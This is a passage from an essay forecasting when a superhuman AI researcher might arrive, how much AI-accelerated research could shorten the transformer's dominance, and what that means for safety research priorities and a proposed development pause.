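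Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simpler extrapolations from such data mostly place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

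The forecast changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Anyone who plans research around a value of h should therefore expect to revise it and prefer projects that are useful for more than one value.

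If h is about one year, the transformer has a 91% chance of still being dominant, and leading developers are probably already testing most of the techniques the first superhuman researcher will use. But outsiders may not be able to read about them until after a model that uses them is released, as with o1-preview, so at this range secrecy could limit safety research more than the pace of invention does.

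Forethought also thinks that a short wait favours the current paradigm, and that this may be good for safety. Today's models first learn from human text, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values before developers train them to act on it. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not start with that understanding.

But a year of AI-run research could include more change than a year of human research. If research runs at s times its historical pace, and designs turn over s times as fast, then h calendar years count as s × h ordinary ones. For an arrival two years away, again with a 9% risk per ordinary year:

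| Pace of research (s) | Equivalent ordinary years | Transformer still dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83% |
| 1.7 | 3.4 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 20 | 15% |

Faster progress would also shorten lead times. At 2.5 times the usual pace, two years would bring as much progress as five years do now. The chance that a winning technique is already published two years ahead and can be picked out would therefore fall from 30% to 6%, the current chance at five years.

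If research speeds up, model designs may not change proportionally faster. Much of the extra progress could come from better data and faster software, which don't change the architecture. Pre-training a frontier model would still take weeks or months, and AI researchers would compete for the same chips. But they could also retest hundreds of neglected proposals, as Narang's team did with a few dozen, and shorten the years that have usually passed between a technique's publication and its first demonstration. A 1.7-fold speed-up probably changes the outlook for the transformer only slightly, while a 10-fold speed-up would make almost any forecast about designs unreliable after a few months.

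The first superhuman researcher and the systems it builds call for different preparation. The first will probably resemble current models, so studying them is a reasonable way to prepare for it. Its successors could have designs that nobody has thought of, and Ord's point that later tools can make the same work easier applies especially to them. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, if AI systems will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, a year of human work done on it today loses about 99% of its value. If there is only a 50% chance of that happening in time, it loses about half. The case for leaving a question to future AI is therefore strong only when people can be nearly certain that the help will be timely and trustworthy.

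Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would give safety researchers more time, and the systems they study would change less than usual during it. The second benefit depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped only large training runs, researchers could keep publishing and testing new designs at small scale, and developers might adopt several at once when the pause ended.
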